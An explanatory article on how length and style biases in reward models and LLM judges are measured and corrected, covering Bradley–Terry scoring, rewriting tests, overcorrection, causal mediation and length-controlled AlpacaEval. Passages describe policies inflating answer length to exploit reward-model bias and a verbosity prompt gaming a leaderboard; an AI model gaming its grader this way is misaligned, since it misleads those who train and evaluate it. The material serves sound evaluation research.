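# Side effects of length and style penalties in reward models and LLM judges

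## Why scores are corrected for length and style

Developers of large language models have more answers to grade than people could read, so they use other models for most of the grading. Some of these graders are reward models, which learn from human or AI preferences to give an answer a single number. Others are LLM judges, which are ordinary language models prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. Both tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, even when the extra text adds nothing, so developers correct the scores. But a correction that is too strong also lowers the scores of answers that are long because they are thorough.

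### From comparisons to scores

Most grading starts with a pairwise comparison. Someone reads a question and two answers and says which answer is better. To turn many such verdicts into scores, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the scores:

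P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, A wins about 73% of the time. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. If the grader adds 1.5 points to B only because B is longer, B's score rises to 2.5 and A's chance of winning drops to 38%, even though A is still the better answer.

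A reward model learns its scores from a large set of these comparisons. For each pair, training computes the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss, which training minimizes. The loss is 0.31 if the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning, and 1.31 if it gives that answer a 27% chance. The data record which answer won but not why, so the model can lower its loss by rewarding any feature that tends to accompany the winner, and length is an easy feature to learn.

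An LLM judge needs no such training. It receives the question, one or two answers and some instructions, and returns a grade or a verdict (A, B or a tie). Benchmarks average these verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a baseline's.

Reward models matter most during reinforcement learning, where developers use their scores to train another model, called the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the reward a term that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Over thousands of updates, the policy produces more of whatever the reward model scores too highly. A small bias towards longer answers, barely noticeable in one comparison, can end up lengthening every answer the policy writes.

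### The first measurements

Early systems trained against reward models did learn to write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of long answers to open questions, upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site, and machine-generated preferences between chat replies. They then trained a small language model, Llama-7B, against each reward model. Its answers grew longer in all three settings, and on the open questions the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

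To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on the open questions, compared with 27% for chat and 53% for the technical questions, where the answers were probably too close to the length limit to grow much.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. On the open questions, simulated annotators preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for training with the real reward model. This small gap is slightly weaker evidence against the reward model than it seems. The annotators were language models and may have had a length bias of their own. Length-only training must also have changed something besides length, because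 the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than the answers from length-only training. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out empty repetition and pushed the policy towards fuller description.

The preference data favored longer answers only moderately, and always picking the longer one would have matched the labels between 56% and 63% of the time. The reward models favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.55 to 0.72. The models gave similar rewards to both answers in most training pairs. When the rewards differed widely, the longer answer usually had the higher one, including in the pairs the models got wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) still attributes reward models' use of length as a stand-in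 for quality to the surplus of long answers among the winners in preference data.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies and used it to score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model. Longer answers tended to get higher scores. They explain that annotators may themselves prefer longer text, which lets the reward model use length as a shortcut.

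None of these correlations proves length bias in the strict sense, where an answer's length changes its score even though its correctness and useful content stay the same. Longer answers may contain more useful content, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length can be legitimate.

### Is the bias still there?

If longer answers win because they are better, people should choose them too, so one way to check is to compare the graders' choices with people's.

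*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a length bias of 17.3 for one LLM judge, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, and 12.9 for human raters. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the rater chose the longer answer, minus the percentage in which the rater chose the shorter one. The answers were recorded speech, so length was measured in seconds of audio, and the measure does not control for quality. Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer answer in 58.6% of comparisons and the humans in 56.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals. GPT-4o Realtime had a length bias of 14.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.1, well below the humans. The figures show that people and judges both lean towards longer replies, but not that judges in general lean further.

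Better evidence comes from text. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had twelve models from 2024 and 2025 judge the same pairs. Ten of the twelve chose the longer answer more often than people did. On average, the models chose it 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between models and people vanished when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, and it reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. The researchers acknowledge that length and content vary together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. A model might, for instance, give more credit than a person does for real extra detail.

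Two other studies from 2026 suggest how much the effect varies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical question answering, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better when the same judge ranked answers to the same question. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that longer answers were associated with win rates 5.9 to 11.2 points higher for judges built on Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but finds no significant effect for Skywork, a trained reward model.

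The other approach is to edit the answers so that length is, as nearly as possible, the only thing that changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs in which people had already picked a winner, then had a language model rewrite the better answer to be shorter and the worse one to be longer. A second model threw out the pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. The researchers then counted how many of a grader's originally correct verdicts flipped:

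| Grader | Type | Correct verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | LLM judge | 66.0% |
| o4-mini | LLM judge | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 22.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | LLM judge | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 15.5% |

Some of those flips may be justified, since shortening an answer can remove content without the filter detecting the loss. But it is hard to explain a flip rate of 66% this way, or the sixfold spread between judges given the same test.

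Length bias can also favour shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded answers to nearly three times their length, so that the right verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short one. Formatting had a larger effect than length. All five judges tested favoured an answer with markdown (headers, bold text, lists) over the same content in plain prose, four of them strongly.

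Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), however, found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026, on 2,391 pairs of chat answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. No judge's correlation exceeded 0.011. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which clearly favored padded answers in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.0025.

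Both results could be right. When two answers differ mainly in padding, a judge has little except length to go on, whereas real answers also differ in quality, which may outweigh the effect of length. The raw correlation between length and score can also be near zero despite a bias if the longer answers in the set happen to be weaker. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to the one rubric they used. Length bias is probably real but specific to particular graders and material. A correction tuned on one grader may therefore be far too strong for another, and it will introduce a bias if that grader had none.

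### Where a correction can enter

Developers can correct for length and style at four points. They can change the reward model through its training data or its design. They can also leave the reward model alone and subtract a length penalty, a deduction that grows with the length of the answer, from the reward during reinforcement learning. With an LLM judge, a simpler option is to write into the instructions that length and formatting should not count. Finally, they can adjust the evaluation score. After judges or human voters give their verdicts, a statistical adjustment estimates what the result would have been if the compared answers had matched in length or in other style features, meaning countable surface properties such as headers, bold text and lists. This is called length control or style control, and two well-known rankings, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena (now Arena), use it.

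The effect of a mistake depends on where the correction is applied. A bad adjustment to an evaluation score puts models in the wrong order on a leaderboard, while a bad reward model or length penalty changes what the policy learns in training.

### Four answers to one question

Overcorrection is a correction so strong or so uniform that it lowers the scores of answers that are long because they contain correct, useful content. Suppose the question is what an £80 coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 25% and then takes another 10% off the reduced price. Here are four possible answers.

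- **Short correct:** "£54."
- **Long correct:** "£54. The first cut takes 25% off £80 and leaves £60. The second takes 10% off £60, not off £80, and leaves £54. Together they come to 32.5% off, not 35%."
- **Padded correct:** "Great question! Discounts can be confusing, and it is always worth checking a price before you buy. Having looked closely at both of the reductions you mention, the final price of the coat is £54. Hope that helps!"
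- **Short wrong:** "£52."

Suppose a reward model gives the answers the invented scores in the first column below. The other columns show the scores after a light length penalty, which takes 0.8 points off each of the two longer answers, and a heavy one, which takes 2.5 points off each.

| Answer | No penalty | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Long correct | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
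| Padded correct | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Short wrong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With no penalty, length bias makes the padded answer beat the short correct one. With the light penalty, the short correct answer beats the padded one, and the long correct answer still scores highest. With the heavy penalty, the wrong answer, £52, outscores the long correct one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the long correct answer's chance of beating the wrong one falls from 88% to 38%.

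Ranking the short wrong answer above either the long correct one or the padded one is an error, whatever the reader's tastes. The correction isn't always the cause, because a grader that cannot do the arithmetic might score £52 higher anyway. To attribute the error to the correction, one has to show that the answers were ranked correctly without it.

The choice between a short correct answer and a padded correct one is a matter of taste. Both give the right price, and some people like a chatty reply. Most developers prefer the short answer, and the corrections are meant to remove padding.

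Whether the short or the long correct answer is better depends on who is asking. A shopper at the till wants the number, while a student who had added 25% and 10% together needs the working. A correction that always ranks the short answer first changes what the score measures, from which answer is better to something like which is better for a person in a hurry. That may be a reasonable thing to measure, but it is overcorrection for the student.

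In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on real grade-school maths questions. Each question had a concise correct answer, a wordier version of it and an incorrect answer, averaging 171, 477 and 184 words respectively. Their criterion is that wordiness alone should never make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer; they don't require it to be neutral about length in general. Several recent reward models, whose developers had chosen the training data to reduce the preference for long answers, can rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one, which is the opposite of the older models' failure.

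## When removing length also removes quality

Every correction for length depends on an estimate of how much of a score comes from length alone. This is hard to estimate because a long answer may win for its length, its extra content or both, and a table of lengths and verdicts can look the same in each case.

### Mediators and confounders

Length can play two causal roles here. One is as a mediator, a link in a causal chain. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines a mediator as a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. If one model writes longer answers than another and the judge scores longer answers higher, length is a mediator because the choice of model changes the length, which changes the verdict.

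A confounder is a common cause of two things. Suppose a model was trained on a lot of text about tax and little about gardening, so it writes long, accurate answers to tax questions and short, vague ones to gardening questions. Its longer answers will win more often even if the judge ignores length, because the amount of training text on a topic affects both the length of the answer and the verdict.

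*Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* points out that statistical association alone can't distinguish a mediator from a confounder. The analyst has to decide on other grounds. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), who developed the length control for AlpacaEval in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat length as an unwanted mediator. They aim to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is how much the outcome would change, on average, if the cause changed while the mediator stayed at a fixed level. For a benchmark, that means swapping one model for another while holding answer length constant.

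Estimating a controlled direct effect requires adjusting for anything that affects both the cause and the outcome, and for anything that affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* sets out these two conditions for epidemiology. A benchmark easily meets the first because every model answers the same questions. The second is harder to meet. In the tax and gardening example, the model's knowledge affects both length and verdict, but the data don't record it. Chatbot Arena's developers acknowledge that their style control may leave out confounders of this kind.

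Even a perfect estimate of the direct effect deliberately excludes any effect that passes through the variable being held constant. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* explains this for studies that compare the health of immigrants and non-immigrants. If country of birth changes a risk factor that in turn changes health, adjusting for the risk factor removes that part of the difference between the groups. The adjusted figure no longer measures the overall difference in health, which is often what the researchers wanted. Similarly, a model that wins because its longer answers explain more will lose credit for the explanations once an analyst holds length constant.

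### How large the error can be

A short calculation gives the size of the error. Take a benchmark that compares a model with a baseline, prompt by prompt. On prompt i, let dᵢ be the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, in some convenient unit, and suppose that

log-odds of winning = θ + β·dᵢ + qᵢ

The log-odds are the difference between the two Bradley–Terry scores, so 0.4 means about a 60% chance of winning. θ is the model's average quality margin over the baseline, and β is the pure length bias per unit of d. The last term, qᵢ, is how much better or worse the model does on prompt i than its own average. It averages zero across the prompts but rises by k per unit of d. A positive k means that the model tends to write more on the prompts where it does better.

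Nobody observes q, so the analyst regresses the verdicts on d alone. Write d̄ for the average length difference. The part of q that moves with length is k·(dᵢ − d̄), and putting it into the formula gives

θ + β·dᵢ + k·(dᵢ − d̄) = (θ − k·d̄) + (β + k)·dᵢ

The regression finds a slope of β + k, and the analyst takes all of it for length bias. To correct for length, the analyst then sets d to zero and gets θ − k·d̄ instead of θ. If k is positive, that is too low for a model that writes more than the baseline and too high for one that writes less. (Variation in q that has nothing to do with length also pulls the estimates of a logistic regression towards zero. The numbers below ignore that.)

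These invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. Let θ = 0.4, β = 0.3 and k = 0.5, and take two models that should both have a 60% win rate. One writes longer answers than the baseline, with an average d of 0.8, and the other writes shorter ones, with an average d of −0.8. The first model's corrected log-odds are 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, which is a 50% win rate. The second model's are 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is a 69% win rate.

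| Win rate | Longer than baseline | Shorter than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved | 60% | 60% |
| Uncorrected, at the average length difference | 65% | 54% |
| Corrected to equal length | 50% | 69% |

The correction puts the terse model 19 points ahead of an equally good rival. Without it, the longer-winded model would have led by 11 points, so the correction replaces one bias with a larger one in the opposite direction. This happens because k is larger than β. In log-odds, the uncorrected score is off by β·d̄ in favor of the longer-winded model, and the corrected score is off by k·d̄ in favor of the terse one. If the values of β and k were swapped, the longer-winded model would score 69% uncorrected and 54% corrected, and the correction would be an improvement, though an imperfect one.

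If β and k are both positive, the deserved win rate lies between the uncorrected and corrected rates, but the regression cannot determine where. For the wordier model, it gives a slope of 0.8 and a corrected value of zero. These results are equally consistent with a deserved win rate of 50%, if all of the slope is bias, and 65%, if none of it is. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would make the slope estimate more precise but would not show how much of the slope is bias.

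There is also no guarantee that k is positive. A model may ramble when it is stuck on a hard problem, so that its longest answers are its worst and length control makes it look better than it is. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that on mathematical reasoning, standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions, even though the test used only solutions that had won their comparisons. The researchers interpret this as unwanted sensitivity to length. They may be right, but scores would also fall with length if the longer solutions contained more mistakes.

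The slope k can also differ between questions. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) attributes models' verbosity to the mistaken assumption that people always prefer longer answers. It would be just as wrong to assume that people always prefer shorter ones, and a single slope averages over questions that need a page and those that need a word.

If a model almost never writes answers as short as the baseline's, the analyst has little or no data near d = 0 and must extend the fitted line beyond the data. Statisticians call this a violation of positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the possibility that one of its own results has this problem. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote answers that were 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate looked too high compared with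 its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known right answers. If so, the extrapolation favoured a long-winded model, the reverse of the error in the worked example. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers to provide some data for the comparison at equal length.

### Which question the score should answer

A defender of length control can reply that the 50% in the example is correct. The score estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, so it should exclude any benefit from the extra length. Dubois and colleagues list among their limitations the simplifying assumption that one wants to compare the models as if their answers had the same length.

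There are good reasons to control for length. One sentence in a prompt can make most models write more or less, so the length of an answer is weak evidence about the model behind it. A company that will cap its chatbot's replies at 200 words needs to know which model is best at that length, and a win with a 600-word answer doesn't help it. But someone who will read the answers as written wants to know which ones are better at their original length. For that reader, 60% is the right figure and 50% is an overcorrection. Part of the dispute is therefore about which question to ask, which more data can't settle.

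But the reply only works for some kinds of k. If cutting the model's answers to the baseline's length would really remove useful content at the rate k, the model would win 50% at equal length, and the corrected score would be right. Suppose instead that k comes from the model's uneven knowledge, as with tax and gardening, and that the model could have said the same things in fewer words. Shortening its answers would then remove no useful content, and it would still win 60% at equal length. In that case, the corrected score is wrong even as an estimate of the win rate at equal length.

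A comparison at equal length also depends on which length is chosen, since one model may be better at 100 words and another at 600. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that, with interactions of this kind, the controlled direct effect takes a different value at each level of the mediator, which here is length. AlpacaEval uses the baseline's length by convention, not because it suits the question.

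Rewriting tests such as Zhou and colleagues' are one way to separate β from k. *RATE* (2024) takes more care over the rewriting. It has a language model make each answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, then has the model rewrite the result back to the original length. It compares the two rewrites, so that both carry the model's habits of phrasing. On both datasets used for length, ELI5 (plain-language explanations) and IMDB (film reviews), estimates from single rewrites differed from those that used the second rewrite. An estimate of pure length bias can therefore depend a good deal on how the experimenter edits the text. No rewriter can add 200 words to an answer without adding either content or padding, and padding can make the answer worse to read.

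### Desirability and information mass

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, splitting quality into two parts, only one of which depends on length. Desirability is the probability that a rater accepts the answer given the instruction. It covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and the paper defines it as independent of length. For example, a short insult is as toxic as a long one. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length.

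They measure information mass as conditional entropy, roughly the variety in the answers that the instructions do not account for. One appendix computes it from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text, and another describes it as an average over tokens. Neither version measures whether the information is true, so an answer full of varied, confident falsehoods could have a large information mass.

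Their experiments use the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as both the model under test and the judge. They varied desirability by prompting GPT-4 to write answers with particular virtues or faults, and regenerated these answers until their average information mass matched that of GPT-4's ordinary answers. They varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The table gives the win rate of each kind of answer against GPT-4's ordinary answers.

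| Kind of answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Logical | 57.1% |
| Relevant | 54.0% |
| Ordinary answer pasted three times | 13.0% |
| Inconsistent | 10.6% |
| Full of trivia and digressions | 9.3% |
| Biased | 7.8% |
| Toxic | 4.2% |
| Illogical | 3.0% |
| Detailed (488 words on average) | 66.3% |
| Concise (112 words on average) | 16.0% |

GPT-4's ordinary answers averaged 373 words. The ordering was the same on five other sets of instructions, where concise answers won 9% to 22% of the time and detailed answers won 56% to 77%.

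The first group of results suggests that this judge does not reward length for its own sake. It heavily marked down answers that were pasted three times, and it also rejected digressions. When Hu and colleagues used a much smaller judge, Llama3-8B, the pasted answers won far more often, so resistance to crude padding depends on the judge. This is consistent with the differences between graders in the rewriting test.

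The second group is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects verdicts mainly through information mass. But an instruction to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly changes what an answer says, and they did not check that the concise and detailed answers were equally correct, so the detailed answers may have won because they were better. When 25 technology professionals and researchers judged the same answers, the concise ones won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%, a difference of 51 points. The difference was 50 points with GPT-4 as judge, so the comparison does not suggest that GPT-4 overvalued detail relative to these readers.

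The split between the two parts is also less clear than their definitions suggest. Hu and colleagues count completeness as information mass, but a proof that omits a necessary step is both incomplete and incorrect. In an earlier version of the work, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treated quality as proportional to the sum of the two parts, so an evaluator could have subtracted information mass and kept the rest. In the published version, they claim only that quality depends on both. This is easier to defend, since more information is useful in a sound answer but worth little in a wrong one. However, it leaves evaluators with no simple quantity to subtract.

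### Comparing answers of matching length

Hu and colleagues' remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length instead of using a regression. Ordinary AlpacaEval compares every model's answer to an instruction with the same baseline answer. For AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same length range.

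In one of their examples of the error they want to prevent, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. Given a redundant answer of more than 500 words and a much shorter reference, GPT-4 chose the long one, while people chose the short one. When the reference was of similar length, GPT-4 and the people agreed.

Length matching also helps show how much of an apparent improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO lengthened the answers by roughly 40%. It raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, and the smallest model's by 4.7 and 3.2 points. All these win rates are below 20%, where a one-point gain is a larger change in log-odds than it is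 near 50%, so log-odds are a fairer scale. On that scale, between 53% and 67% of the gain remains after matching. Much of the gain therefore came from something other than length.

The human study allows a rough check on regression-based length control. Hu and colleagues had three models answer the instructions in three ways: concisely, in detail, and with a "quality enhancement" prompt that asks for depth, relevance and logic. The raters compared each set of answers with the usual AlpacaEval reference and also with references of matching length.

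| Model and prompt | People, usual reference | Length-controlled win rate | People, matching reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4, quality enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, quality enhancement | 53.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% |
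| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, quality enhancement | 46.6% | 40.6% | 43.2% |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns of figures and conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable. The comparison is a little unfair. The raters in the first column saw answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled score estimates preference at equal length, so the two should differ. They also point out that GPT-4's verdicts on AdapAlpaca came within about 1.2 points of people's. That is reassuring about GPT-4 as a judge of these pairs, but it can't show that matching lengths is the right correction, because GPT-4 and the people judged the same pairs.

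The last column is a better standard for comparison because it shows how people judged answers of roughly equal length. By that standard, the length-controlled score is too high for all three sets of concise answers and too low for the other six. A positive k would produce this pattern if the detailed answers were longer than the baseline's, as GPT-4's were. The errors are largest for the concise answers from Llama and Qwen, at 18 and 22 points. People disliked those answers about as much against a short reference as against a long one, which suggests that brevity was not their main fault, but length control still raised their scores for being short.

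This evidence is only suggestive. The length-controlled scores come from GPT-4's verdicts, and even without correction, GPT-4 scored the concise answers 4 to 5 points higher than people did. That difference could account for most of the gap in the GPT-4 row, but not in the other two. The basis of comparison also changes, because a short answer is now compared with another short answer, whereas the regression estimates how it would have done at the baseline's length.

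Unlike a regression, matching needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect. It also avoids the extrapolation to d = 0, because every verdict compares two answers that were actually written. But the match is loose, since a 20-word answer and a 190-word reference fall in the same range. GPT-4's concise answers averaged 112 words, and the references they were compared with averaged 146.

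The quality of the references may also vary with length. Hu and colleagues had five annotators rate samples from each length range for confusion, redundancy and vagueness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Redundancy rose from 1.33 in the shortest range to 1.57 in the longest, and the other two scores rose less. These increases were small, but the annotators did not rate correctness. Against GPT-4's original answers, the references won 21% of the time in the shortest range, 71% in the 600–800-word range and 67% in the longest. A model that writes 700 words per answer is therefore compared with much stronger references than one that writes 150.

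As a result, two models' AdapAlpaca scores are hard to compare. Each score measures how well a model does against GPT-4 at the model's own usual length, but not whether that length was a good choice. In the example of the £80 coat, "£54" would be compared with a short reference that also gives the price, and the answer with the working would be compared with a longer reference that also shows the working. Both models could score 50%, which wouldn't help a student who needed the working choose between them.

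## Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a regression to AlpacaEval that produces the length-controlled win rate. This became the benchmark's default score and still appears in papers on training language models. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca as an alternative to the regression.

AlpacaEval grew out of a development tool for Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford. Its developers did not correct for length at first, because people seemed to share the judge's preference for longer answers. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the original GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time and crowd workers chose it 64% of the time. Always picking the longer answer agreed with the majority of human raters in 62.2% of cases, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater.

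AlpacaEval's public leaderboard gave developers a reason to exploit the preference for longer answers, and a one-line prompt was enough to do it. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64.3%.

### How the score is calculated

AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple instructions in English. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also judges them against the tested model's answers. The software randomizes the order of the two answers, and the judge picks the better one with a single token. AlpacaEval records the probability the judge assigned to the tested model's answer, rather than a win or a loss. The raw win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities.

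Length control fits a logistic regression to those probabilities. With a fixed baseline, the formula for instruction x comes down to

log-odds of winning = θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψ·γₓ

The first term, θ, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.

The second term is the effect of length, scaled by the coefficient φ. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across the instructions. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. It gives 0.46 for a difference of half a standard deviation, 0.76 for one and 0.96 for two, and it never exceeds 1.

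The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. γₓ measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects this model's chances of winning. For example, if the baseline is bad at riddles, most models will do better against it on riddles, whatever the length of their answers.

Dubois and colleagues fit the formula in two stages. They first run one regression across all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ fixed at 1, to estimate γₓ for each instruction. They then keep those values and estimate θ, φ and ψ separately for each model from its own 805 comparisons. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average what remains:

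length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ψ·γₓ))

The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 30% against another, the second scores 70% against the first.

This example uses three instructions and invented coefficients. Let s be 800 characters, θ = −0.4, φ = 0.8 and ψ = 1.

| Instruction | Length difference | tanh(Δ/s) | γₓ | Chance of winning, with length term | Chance of winning, without it |
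|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1,600 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 70.5% | 52.5% |
| B | +800 | 0.76 | 0 | 55.2% | 40.1% |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Average | | | | 51.5% | 40.5% |

For instruction A, the log-odds with the length term are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.5 = 0.87, or a 70.5% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers them to 0.1, or 52.5%. Overall, the model narrowly beats the baseline before the length correction but clearly loses after it.

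### A separate length coefficient for each model

Dubois and colleagues say they fit each model separately so that adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. This choice also affects which models the correction helps.

The coefficient φ depends on whether this model's longer answers win more often than its shorter ones. Like the slope in the omitted-variable calculation above, it absorbs any tendency of the model to write more where it does better. If a model with that tendency usually writes more than the baseline, its corrected score is too low. The instruction term accounts only for difficulty that affects models in general, so it cannot capture one model's unusual strength in a subject such as tax law.

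A single φ for the whole leaderboard would make each model's score depend much less on patterns in its own outputs. It would also penalize length equally for every model, whether the extra text was explanation or padding. Separate coefficients penalize length most for models whose extra length wins the most comparisons. A model can win those comparisons by explaining more as well as by exploiting the judge, so the size of the penalty doesn't track padding. If a model pads its answers and the padding doesn't sway the judge, φ will be around zero and the correction will leave the model's score roughly unchanged.

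The leaderboard from March 2024 shows how much the correction can vary:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 (gpt4_0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
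| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1,364 | 2.9% | 2.9% | down 7 |

Before the correction, the Snorkel model, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Mistral, led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 19 points, and afterwards they were level. Proprietary models, which generally wrote shorter answers, gained, while open models trained with reinforcement learning from preferences lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

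Guanaco-13B fell in the ranking for a different reason. Its answers were shorter than the baseline's, so a shared positive φ would probably have raised its score. Instead, it lost half a point, and models near it in the ranking overtook it. Guanaco-7B's answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, and its score did not change. The two models' own length coefficients were probably close to zero or slightly negative, which would mean that the judge rated their longer answers no higher than their shorter ones.

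### Does it favour terse answers?

If length control favoured terse answers, a model could raise its score by writing less. Dubois and colleagues tested six models with three prompts: a standard one, one asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking for the shortest answer that still contained all the necessary information. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
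|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

Every model scored lower when prompted to be concise, and all but Mixtral scored highest when prompted to be verbose, which is good evidence against the simple form of the charge. The score also became much harder to manipulate with a prompt. The standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the average score, fell from 25% to 10%.

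Thorough answers still win under length control, but possibly by less than they should. Length control raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for concise answers by 19 points, from 22.9%. In log-odds, it removed about 73% of the disadvantage of the concise answers and 89% of the advantage of the verbose ones. Nobody checked how much useful content the concise answers had lost, so we don't know how much it should have removed. Hu and colleagues' raters penalized GPT-4's concise answers more than length control did, even when comparing them with references of similar length.

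To test a wider range of lengths, Hu and colleagues also calculated both win rates for the reference answers that GPT-4 had written to fit their five length ranges. The baseline answers averaged 364 words.

| Average length of GPT-4's answers | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
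| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

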